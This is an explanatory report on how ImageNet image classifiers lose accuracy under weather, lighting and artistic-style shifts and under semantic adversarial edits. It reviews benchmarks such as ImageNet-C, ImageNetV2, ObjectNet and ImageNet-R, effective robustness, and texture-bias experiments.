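# Snow, night and painting styles: how ImageNet classifiers fail under domain shift and under semantic adversarial attack

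## What distribution shift and adversarial examples are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "canoe" or "tabby cat". Today's classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Such a network can do very well on new pictures that resemble its examples and much worse on pictures that do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train a model and those used to test it. For example, the training photographs may show street signs in sunshine, while the test photographs show the same signs in a snowstorm. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has chosen to make a particular model err, although the correct label has stayed the same.

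Much of the work on adversarial examples concerns pixel noise too faint for a person to see, but an attacker can also change the weather or time of day in a picture, or make it look like an oil painting, choosing the details so that the classifier fails. The resulting images can look much like those used to test classifiers under distribution shift. Whether the two kinds of failure are related in any deeper way depends on what "related" means, which is easier to specify after defining some terms.

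### ImageNet and the models trained on it

The usual test dataset is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from 2009. The name usually means ImageNet-1k, a version that the organisers of an annual recognition contest assembled in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. ImageNet's makers searched for each class name on image search engines, in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object.

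*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction to ImageNet's annotators: "photos only, no painting, no drawings". A handful of classes still contain many other kinds of picture. The triceratops class is one, because no photographs of the living animal exist.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring label matches the one recorded label. The contest used a more lenient measure, top-5, which accepts a correct label anywhere among five guesses. The organisers withhold the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers normally test on the 50,000 validation images, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains. According to the same paper, a perfect score is not a sensible target, because an estimated 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects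 from more than one class and some classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", are practically the same. These faults matter less when researchers compare results on the same images before and after a change, because the faults lower both scores.

Strictly, an "ImageNet-trained" model has learned only from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call such a model "standard" if its developers made no special effort to make it robust. They distinguish standard models from those trained on far more data, in some cases a billion Instagram images. This distinction matters for paintings because Instagram contains many of them, so a model trained on its images has probably already seen the supposedly unfamiliar style.

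### Natural and synthetic shift

Taori and colleagues call a distribution shift natural if it arises from unmodified images, such as new photographs from another source or real paintings of the same objects. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images, for example by drawing artificial snowflakes over a validation photograph. Image generators can now also make entirely new pictures on request, which are convenient to count as synthetic too. Either kind can be a weather shift (snow, fog), a lighting shift (night, dusk) or a style shift (painting, sketch), provided that the object's class stays the same.

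With a synthetic shift, the experimenter can add snow to a photograph and keep everything else fixed, but the snow may not look realistic. Real snowy photographs avoid that problem, but they also differ in other ways, such as having different backgrounds and cameras, and probably more huskies among the dogs. A confounding shift is an unintended difference whose effect is mistaken for the effect of the intended one. Synthetic images can have confounding shifts too, because a generator that adds snow to a picture of a dog may also alter the dog.

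Even the ordinary ImageNet test, which is treated as the "no shift" baseline for convenience, involves a little shift. Kisel and colleagues point out that the training images for the class "canoe" mainly show canoes, while the validation images all show kayaks.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and a wrong label l, the attacker looks for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. If r is small enough, a person sees no difference between x and x + r.

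Most later work instead limits the size of the change in advance. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 under this measure lets the attacker change every value in the image, but none by more than four steps. Another common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which permits a large change in a few places if the other values stay the same.

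The attacker looks for the most harmful change within the budget. The standard method uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, brings any that exceed the budget back within it, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack for changes with a fixed budget.

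The budget guarantees that the correct label survives. Nobody needs to check whether a panda is still a panda after a change of four steps in 255. Adding snow changes pixel values much more, so any budget small enough to be safe rules it out. A semantic attack, which changes a nameable property of the image, therefore needs some other limit, such as a range of permitted snow densities or a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. This limit is looser, so somebody has to verify that the object is still recognisable. There is still a case for studying semantic attacks, because a real attacker has little reason to stay within four steps in 255. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the security case for the standard small-change rules is weak compared with other possible rules.

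### Random settings and chosen settings

T(x, s) denotes image x changed with settings s. For snow, s might set how heavily it falls and where each flake lies. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) use a function of this form, with settings that range from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. They note that the familiar pixel attack is the special case T(x, s) = x + s.

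Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of x, and S the set of allowed settings. Then there are two ways to score the model:

Average-case accuracy = the expected share of images with f(T(x, s)) = y, when s is a random draw from S.

Worst-case accuracy = the share of images with f(T(x, s)) = y for every s in S.

Suppose that each image has 100 possible snowfalls, all equally likely, and that the model misclassifies the image under 3 of them. Average-case accuracy is then 97%, but worst-case accuracy is 0%, because every image has at least one snowfall that causes an error. The model and its errors are the same in both cases, and the figures differ only because the first assumes the snowfall is random and the second assumes an adversary chooses it.

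The gap depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose instead that 3% of the images fail under all 100 snowfalls and the other 97% never fail. Average-case accuracy is still 97%, and now worst-case accuracy is 97% as well. So the average puts a ceiling on the worst case and otherwise says little about it. (A single failing snowfall per image would already be enough for an average of 99% and a worst case of 0%.)

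Worst-case accuracy also depends on the attacker choosing a new snowfall for each image. If the three failing snowfalls differ from image to image and are spread evenly over the 100, then any one snowfall, applied to the whole test set, causes errors on only 3% of the images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) draws a similar contrast between average-case and worst-case performance, but its worst-case formula takes a minimum over one change shared by all images. Read literally, that formula would give 97% in the toy example. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial robustness by the distance from each image to its nearest error, and this report likewise defines worst-case accuracy image by image.

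In practice, S is usually far too large to search completely. In the toy example, an attacker who tries ten different random snowfalls on each image will find one that fails for about 27% of the images, and would report an accuracy of 73% when the true worst-case accuracy is 0%. Worst-case accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better search can only lower. Worst-case accuracy can also be misleadingly low if S includes a blizzard that hides the object completely, since any classifier would then do worse, and so would people.

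*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that the worst case gives far too much weight to rare accidents, and proposes a measure between the average and the worst case. It counts an image as a failure only if the model errs on more than a chosen fraction of the settings. The toy model scores 100% when that fraction is 5% and 0% when it is 2%. The measure seems reasonable for a camera on a winter road, where snow falls by chance, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker, who can deliberately choose the rare settings that cause errors.

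### Adversarial training, diffusion editing and CLIP

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem: find the weights that minimise the expected value of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Each training step attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked images correctly. Each batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The attack doesn't have to use pixel noise, and Robey, Hassani and Pappas propose one that searches over snow settings instead.

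A diffusion model is trained to estimate the noise that has been added to pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from random noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until an image emerges. A diffusion-based editor also takes two inputs at every step, the original picture and a written instruction such as "make it snow". *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor of this type, which works on a compressed code for the image and converts it back to pixels at the end. Two numbers control how strongly the original picture and the instruction steer the result, and a different starting noise gives a different snowfall. The starting noise, the wording and the steering strengths together make up s in T(x, s). An edit is benign if these are chosen without reference to any classifier's errors, and adversarial if some of these are optimised to make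 a classifier err.

CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the two lists close together for an image and its own caption, and pushes them apart for mismatched pairs. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a canoe", and picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's. This requires no training on ImageNet, but the result depends on the class names. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Research in this field uses CLIP both as a classifier to test and as the part of an image editor that encodes the text instruction. CLIP's training images surely included many drawings and paintings, so a sketch that is a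 large shift for an ImageNet-trained model may be hardly any shift for CLIP.

### Three claims of resemblance

To say that snow, night or a painting style "resembles" an adversarial edit can mean at least three things:

1. The visible changes are of the same kind.
2. Both exploit the same weakness in the model.
3. Robustness to one predicts, or produces, robustness to the other.

Supporting the claim about visible changes requires looking at the pictures, preferably with judges who don't know which are which. The classifier's accuracy is not relevant to this claim. The claim is easy to accept for broad categories, since Liu and colleagues list weather, lighting and image style among the things their attack edits. It is harder to establish that adversarial snow is only snow, because an optimised edit might add flakes along with a faint pattern that actually causes the misclassification.

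Establishing a shared weakness takes evidence about the model, such as whether the two kinds of error lie in the same region of the space of possible images or depend on the same cues, like surface texture. Low accuracy in both tests is not enough, because a model can fail each test for a different reason. Ford and colleagues call errors in random noise and small adversarial changes "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", but their claim is about pixel noise, and extending it to snow or oil paint takes a separate argument.

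Showing that robustness to one kind of change predicts robustness to another requires many models, each scored on both tests, and some allowance for the fact that better models tend to do better at everything. One such allowance is effective robustness, the accuracy on a shifted test beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Showing that one kind of robustness causes the other requires training a model against one kind of change and comparing it, on the other kind, with an otherwise identical model that did not get that training. The result may well hold in only one direction.

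None of the three claims implies the others. Two snowy pictures might look alike but fool a classifier for different reasons. Chance snow might cover a bird's beak, while adversarial snow leaves the beak visible and misleads the classifier through the pattern of the flakes. Ford and colleagues infer from a common cause that improvements in the two kinds of robustness should go together. This is plausible, but training could also repair a shared weakness only near the training examples. A model trained on a larger and more varied collection of images might also improve on both tests for unrelated reasons, so robustness to one could predict robustness to the other without a shared weakness.

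## Simulated weather, real photographs and 204 ImageNet models

### ImageNet-C

The easiest way to test a classifier on snow is to add artificial snow to photographs that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of simulated damage, called corruptions, to ImageNet's validation images. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged copies of the validation set. Three of the corruptions are noise, four are blur, four count as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. None depicts night. The closest are brightness and Gaussian noise, which appears in photographs taken in low light.

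The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a computer-graphics method for making cloudy patterns. It starts with random values at the corners of a grid, fills each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on finer grids with smaller offsets. Each image gets its own pattern. For snow, the benchmark's public code scatters random specks, smears them in one direction so they look like falling flakes, and adds them to a whitened copy of the photograph. For frost, it blends in part of a photograph of ice crystals. The results are recognisable but crude, since the fog doesn't thicken with distance and the snow doesn't settle on surfaces.

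Fog at severity 3 may be harder than brightness at severity 3, so raw error rates are awkward to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012:

Corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

Each score is a network's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100 on everything and lower is better. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that is still a common baseline, scores 78 on snow, 75 on frost and 66 on fog. On undamaged images it would score about 55 (23.9% error against AlexNet's 43.5%), so bad weather shrinks its lead.

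A second score subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing, so it compares how much accuracy the models lose. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, although larger and more densely connected networks did better (ResNeXt-101 scores 80). The comparison is a little unfair to ResNet-50, because AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and has less accuracy left to lose. The next large study directly addressed how to compare models fairly when their clean accuracy differs.

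### New photographs of the same objects

ImageNet-C doesn't test whether a model that is robust to artificial corruption is also robust to unmodified pictures from a new source. Taori and colleagues examined this in 2020 by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which required about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 models trained or modified with techniques intended to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data (these counts add up to 194, not 204). The synthetic conditions include 38 types of corruption, a version of ImageNet with the textures of artworks, and pixel attacks. One of the seven natural test sets, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

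Benjamin Recht and colleagues created ImageNetV2 in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, gathering 10,000 new images of the same 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the result as an 11% to 14% drop in accuracy across a wide range of architectures. People do about equally well on both sets.

ObjectNet is a more deliberate test, with objects photographed at random rotations, from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. Some of its labels may be faulty, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop in accuracy remains after accounting for this.

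Neither set isolates weather, darkness or style. In most of what follows, "natural shift" means ordinary photographs collected in a different way, so the results may not carry over to snow.

### Effective and relative robustness

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the ordinary test to 0.75 on the shifted one, and another's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model gets more of the shifted images right, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. They want to call the first model more robust, since the second may owe its one-point advantage simply to being a better classifier overall.

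Comparing the raw drops would be one way to express this, but it assumes that a typical model loses the same number of points wherever it starts. Taori and colleagues estimate the typical loss from data. They take the standard models only, plot accuracy on the shifted test (acc2) against accuracy on the ordinary test (acc1), and fit a straight line. Before fitting, they convert each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the ratio. Converted back, the line gives a function β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

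ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f)).

Suppose, in the example, that the shift halves every standard model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A standard model with an accuracy of 0.80 goes from four right answers per wrong one to two, so β(0.80) is 0.67. At 0.90, the ratio falls from 9 to 4.5, so β(0.90) is 0.82. The first model then has an effective robustness of about +0.08, and the second about −0.06. The choice of standard models matters because it determines the line, and a different line would give different values.

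A model can score well on ρ by being bad at the ordinary test, since β then expects little of it. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ with the model f that it came from:

τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f).

If the first model in the example had been made by applying a robustness technique to the second, τ would be 0.75 − 0.76 = −0.01. It would have high effective robustness but classify slightly fewer shifted images correctly than the second model. A useful technique should make both effective robustness and τ positive.

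### What the lines showed

The lines fit very well, with an r² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) of 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Standard models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on the new photographs. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted a standard model's new accuracy almost exactly, whatever its architecture. Most of the techniques meant to improve robustness left models on or near the same line.

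The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 percentage points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), trained partly on 300 million images from a private Google collection, reached 1.1 points, meaning its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so the amount of data can't fully explain the gains.

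Taori and colleagues also tested smaller training sets. They shrank the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32, and separately cut the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Accuracy fell each time, but the models stayed on the same line, with no change in effective robustness. This fits the idea that a larger sample of the same kind of picture makes a model more accurate without making it more robust. The experiment doesn't show what kind of additional pictures would help, or what happens with training sets larger than ImageNet.

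ImageNetV2's makers matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who had confirmed that each image showed the object, but a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of that share. Logan Engstrom and colleagues, whose re-analysis Hendrycks and colleagues cite, estimate that the accuracy drop is only 3.6% after correcting for the resulting bias. If they are right, much of the apparent shift came from how the images were selected, and robustness techniques had less to overcome. This objection does not apply to ObjectNet's drop.

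### From simulated damage to real photographs

If the simulated tests are good stand-ins for natural ones, models with high effective robustness on the simulated tests should also have it on the natural ones. Taori and colleagues computed the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, between the two across the non-standard models. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with robustness on ObjectNet. The corresponding figures for pixel attacks were −0.05 and −0.26. Corruption robustness correlated more strongly with robustness on two sets of still frames from videos (0.61 and 0.52).

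An average over 38 corruptions could hide a few good predictors, so they also looked at each corruption alone. These are their correlations for the weather corruptions, for brightness and for the version of ImageNet with artistic textures:

| Simulated change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Still frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Frost | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
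| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Artistic textures | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The weather and brightness rows use the published ImageNet-C files, which have some JPEG compression. When the researchers used their own implementation instead, snow's correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.14 to 0.02 and frost's from 0.15 to −0.12. So even the weak correlations for weather depend partly on the implementation.

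The more promising correlation for brightness doesn't mean that training on brighter images would help. A ResNet-50 trained on the brightness corruption had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, about the same as its baseline. Results from training on simulated weather were no more encouraging. Training on fog reduced ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 71.8%, with an effective robustness of −0.8 points on ImageNetV2. Training on frost reduced ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points, with an effective robustness of +0.3.

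The correlation of r = 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was bound to be low because robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies. Nearly all the models lie within about two points of the line, and with 10,000 test images chance alone moves a single accuracy figure by roughly half a point (somewhat less when comparing models on the same images). It is safer to conclude that large gains on simulated corruptions coexisted with almost no gain on ImageNetV2. For example, one heavily augmented ResNet-50 raised average accuracy under corruption from 42% to 58%, while its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 went from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

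### Do the objections succeed?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, reported much higher correlations. Across 21 models, robustness to ImageNet-C correlated with robustness to ImageNetV2 at 0.857 and to ObjectNet at 0.807. These figures appear to contradict the earlier result.

The two studies, however, measure different things. Laugros and colleagues define robustness as the drop from ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy, with no fitted line. A stronger classifier usually loses fewer points on both tests. In the tables of Taori and colleagues, average accuracy under corruption is 35 points below ordinary accuracy for AlexNet and 23 points below for the much better EfficientNet-B5, although neither had special robustness training. The drops on the two tests can therefore correlate because some classifiers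 are better overall.

Laugros and colleagues state that comparing drops requires models of comparable ordinary accuracy, and that their models meet this condition. This seems inconsistent with their list of models, which runs from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network with web-scale training and includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues measured 70% ordinary accuracy for a ResNet-18, 84% for a large network of the same design trained on Instagram images, and 62% for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the same budget.

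An earlier study of video frames by Keren Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness in video and robustness to colour changes. When Taori and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully cleaned videos, they got correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5. They also tested a model trained on colour-saturated images. It lost only 1 point under saturation, compared with 12 for a baseline, but it lost 18 points on video, compared with 19 for the baseline.

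So the high correlations don't overturn the claim about effective robustness, but somebody choosing among very different models could still use the drop on ImageNet-C to guess which will lose the least accuracy on new photographs. The other main result from Laugros and colleagues is more convincing. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to whether training on one corruption helps with another. The average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and only 0.10 across categories. Test sets that drew equally on all six categories predicted natural robustness somewhat better on average than ImageNet-C did (0.748 against 0.702), although they were considerably better for artistic renditions and worse for ImageNetV2. A single score for "corruption robustness" therefore depends a good deal on which corruptions it includes.

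Hendrycks and colleagues offer the more serious objection, because they changed the training and measured the effect. Their method, DeepAugment, distorts training photographs by passing them through an image-processing network whose weights and internal signals they scramble. They combined it with AugMix, which mixes simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. They then tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions. The combined training cut its error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes hardly changed (7.9% to 8.0%). Training on synthetic distortions therefore improved the model's performance on unmodified images from a different source, and general ability can't explain the improvement.

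They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, which is decent evidence that simulated blur can substitute for real blur.

Taori and colleagues added the new models and ImageNet-R to their testbed and largely confirmed the result. The augmented ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among models that used a robustness technique other than adversarial training.

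The objection therefore refutes any general claim that synthetic training can't help with natural shifts. It doesn't undermine the results for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and Hendrycks and colleagues found similar failures. They trained classifiers on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. The plain ResNet-50's error roughly doubled, to 56.7%, and the augmented versions had error rates between 55.4% and 59.3%. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and occlusion, no method did substantially better than ordinary accuracy predicted. They argue that these augmentations help with shifts in texture and fine local detail but do little about shifts in what the picture contains. This explanation fits all the results above fairly well, though they arrived at it after seeing the data.

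Snow probably involves both. Falling flakes change texture and local detail, as simulated snow does, but real snow also covers the ground and hides parts of objects. None of these three studies compared simulated snow, frost or fog with real photographs of them. The closest evidence is the blur experiment, but blur is much easier to simulate.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found the opposite pattern, robustness to natural shifts without robustness to artificial ones. They called a model robust if it had at least 75% ordinary accuracy and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Three models passed on natural shifts, all trained on huge collections of captioned images, but no model with results on artificial shifts passed on those. CLIP's largest version kept 94% of its accuracy on the natural sets and 68% on the artificial ones.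 Feuer and colleagues suggest this may be partly because many of the artificially damaged images are very hard for people too. Their pass mark is also much cruder than a fitted line. Still, together with the 2020 results, their results suggest that a model can have a lot of either kind of robustness and little of the other.

### Accuracy on the line

Straight-line relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy also appear outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between the two in small-image classification, satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of judging an object's pose. The correlations held across architectures, training settings, training-set sizes and training durations. They were weaker on a dataset of tissue images and on some simulated corruptions of small images. Effective robustness,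 ρ, measures distance from a line, so it means little where the standard models don't form one.

Other researchers soon found conditions under which the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy curves or reverses. One is a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the right answer in training but fails elsewhere. If almost every snowy dog in the training set were a husky, snow would be such a cue. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations turn the line into a moon-shaped curve. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that wrong training labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's shifted error under such conditions. ImageNet has label errors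 too, yet its standard models still followed the line on the 2020 tests, so a reversal is a possibility to check for on each new shift.

The pattern lets people estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracies form a line, agreement, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer, also forms a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can use the agreement line to estimate accuracy. Like the pattern itself, this method is less reliable when there are spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that the agreement curve then lies above the accuracy curve, so the method would overestimate a model's accuracy.

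Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used the pattern and its test sets without repeating the 204-model comparison. *CNS-Bench* (2025) comes closest to a new test. It evaluates 16 ImageNet-trained models on generated images that change gradually, for instance towards a graffiti style. It fits a line relating accuracy on these shifted images to ordinary accuracy, then compares architectures by how far their shifted accuracy falls above or below the line. This is a measure of effective robustness, but a line fitted to 16 models is much less certain than one fitted to 78.

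*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) may help explain why simulated and natural shifts behave differently. It presents a detector for a classifier's confident mistakes, which combines the classifier's confidence with a measure of how typical an image's internal features are of the chosen class. The detector matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, with larger gains on natural sets such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. For simulated corruptions, it was enough to compare an image with the training set as a whole. On natural shifts that comparison could mislead, because the features moved in ways that depended on the class. If that holds generally, simulated damage changes the features of different classes in much the same way, while a change of source affects each class differently, so training on simulated damage would prepare a classifier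 poorly for a change of source. Shin and Kim studied error detection, though, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

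## Why accuracy falls on paintings and sketches

Classifiers lose far more accuracy on paintings and drawings than on new photographs of the same objects. On the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labels 92.1% of ImageNet's photographs but only 36.1% of the artistic renditions. People have much less trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise line drawings of scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs.

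Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that a classifier trained on ImageNet recognises objects mainly by their surface texture, such as fur or bark, which a sketch leaves out and a painting replaces with brush strokes. The other is that ImageNet contains almost no paintings or sketches, and that the classifier would do just as badly on any other kind of picture absent from its training. Changing how a network learns from photographs might help if texture is the problem, whereas missing examples would have to be fixed by adding art to the training set.

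### Three test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R mainly from Flickr, with searches like "lighthouse cartoon". Other search words included "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "sculpture". Paid workers picked out the images that showed the object, and graduate students then checked the labels. The researchers kept only 200 classes, partly because some objects are rare in art (strawberries were easier to find than radiators) and partly because it is hard to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. Classifiers' mistakes on this set are therefore fairly glaring. The set covers several different shifts, since a plush toy has a real texture, though the wrong one for the object, while a line drawing has almost none.

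ImageNet-Sketch is more uniform than ImageNet-R. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, accepting only black-and-white results. They took 100 results per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class, so they added flipped and rotated copies where fewer remained. AlexNet labels 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 12.0% of these sketches. The two test sets overlap, because ImageNet-R includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for its own classes.

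Stylized-ImageNet is a synthetic shift that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They applied style transfer, which redraws one picture in the manner of another, to every ImageNet picture, each time using a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the version they used, a network turns both pictures into stacks of maps, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. The method shifts and rescales every map of the photograph so that its mean and spread match those of the painting's corresponding map, and a second network turns the result back into pixels. Because a map's mean and spread don't depend on where things are, the painting contributes its colours and brushwork but not its layout, and the outlines in the photograph mostly survive.

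A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet has a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on stylised versions of them. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because style transfer also destroys useful information. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on stylised images, it reached 79.0% on them, so about 14 of the 76.5 lost points remained.

CLIP does much better than ResNet-50 on art. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a mid-sized version, ViT-B/16. It scores 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet, well below ResNet-50's 76.1%, but 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. (Its ImageNet-R score is higher than its ImageNet score only because ImageNet-R has 200 classes instead of 1,000.) They also tried more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which use the unlabelled test pictures to adjust the model or its predictions.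 The best scores, from two different methods, were 79.3% on ImageNet-R and 52.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

This version of CLIP dates from 2021. The strongest vision-language models of 2026 are much larger and were trained on far more images, so they very probably score higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Their performance on Stylized-ImageNet is less clear. In 2022, Feuer and colleagues knew of no published Stylized-ImageNet results for the large private models, and they counted algorithmic stylisation among the artificial shifts on which every model they tested fell short.

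### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. They then made a greyscale version, a silhouette and an edge drawing of each picture. They tested people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. People and networks did about equally well on the colour and greyscale pictures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings.

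Geirhos and colleagues point out that a domain shift confounds this evidence for the texture explanation. Silhouettes and edge drawings lack texture, but they are also unlike anything in ImageNet, so the missing-examples explanation predicts the same failure.

They designed the cue-conflict experiment to avoid this problem. Using a slower form of style transfer, they combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The result has roughly the statistics of a natural image, so in principle it is closer than an edge drawing to what the network was trained on. They made 1,280 such images, using only object and texture images that all four networks had classified correctly. If a network failed to label a combined image "cat", it had still classified the original image of that cat correctly.

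Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These shares aren't accuracies, because they leave out every answer that matched neither cue, and both people and networks gave many of those. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

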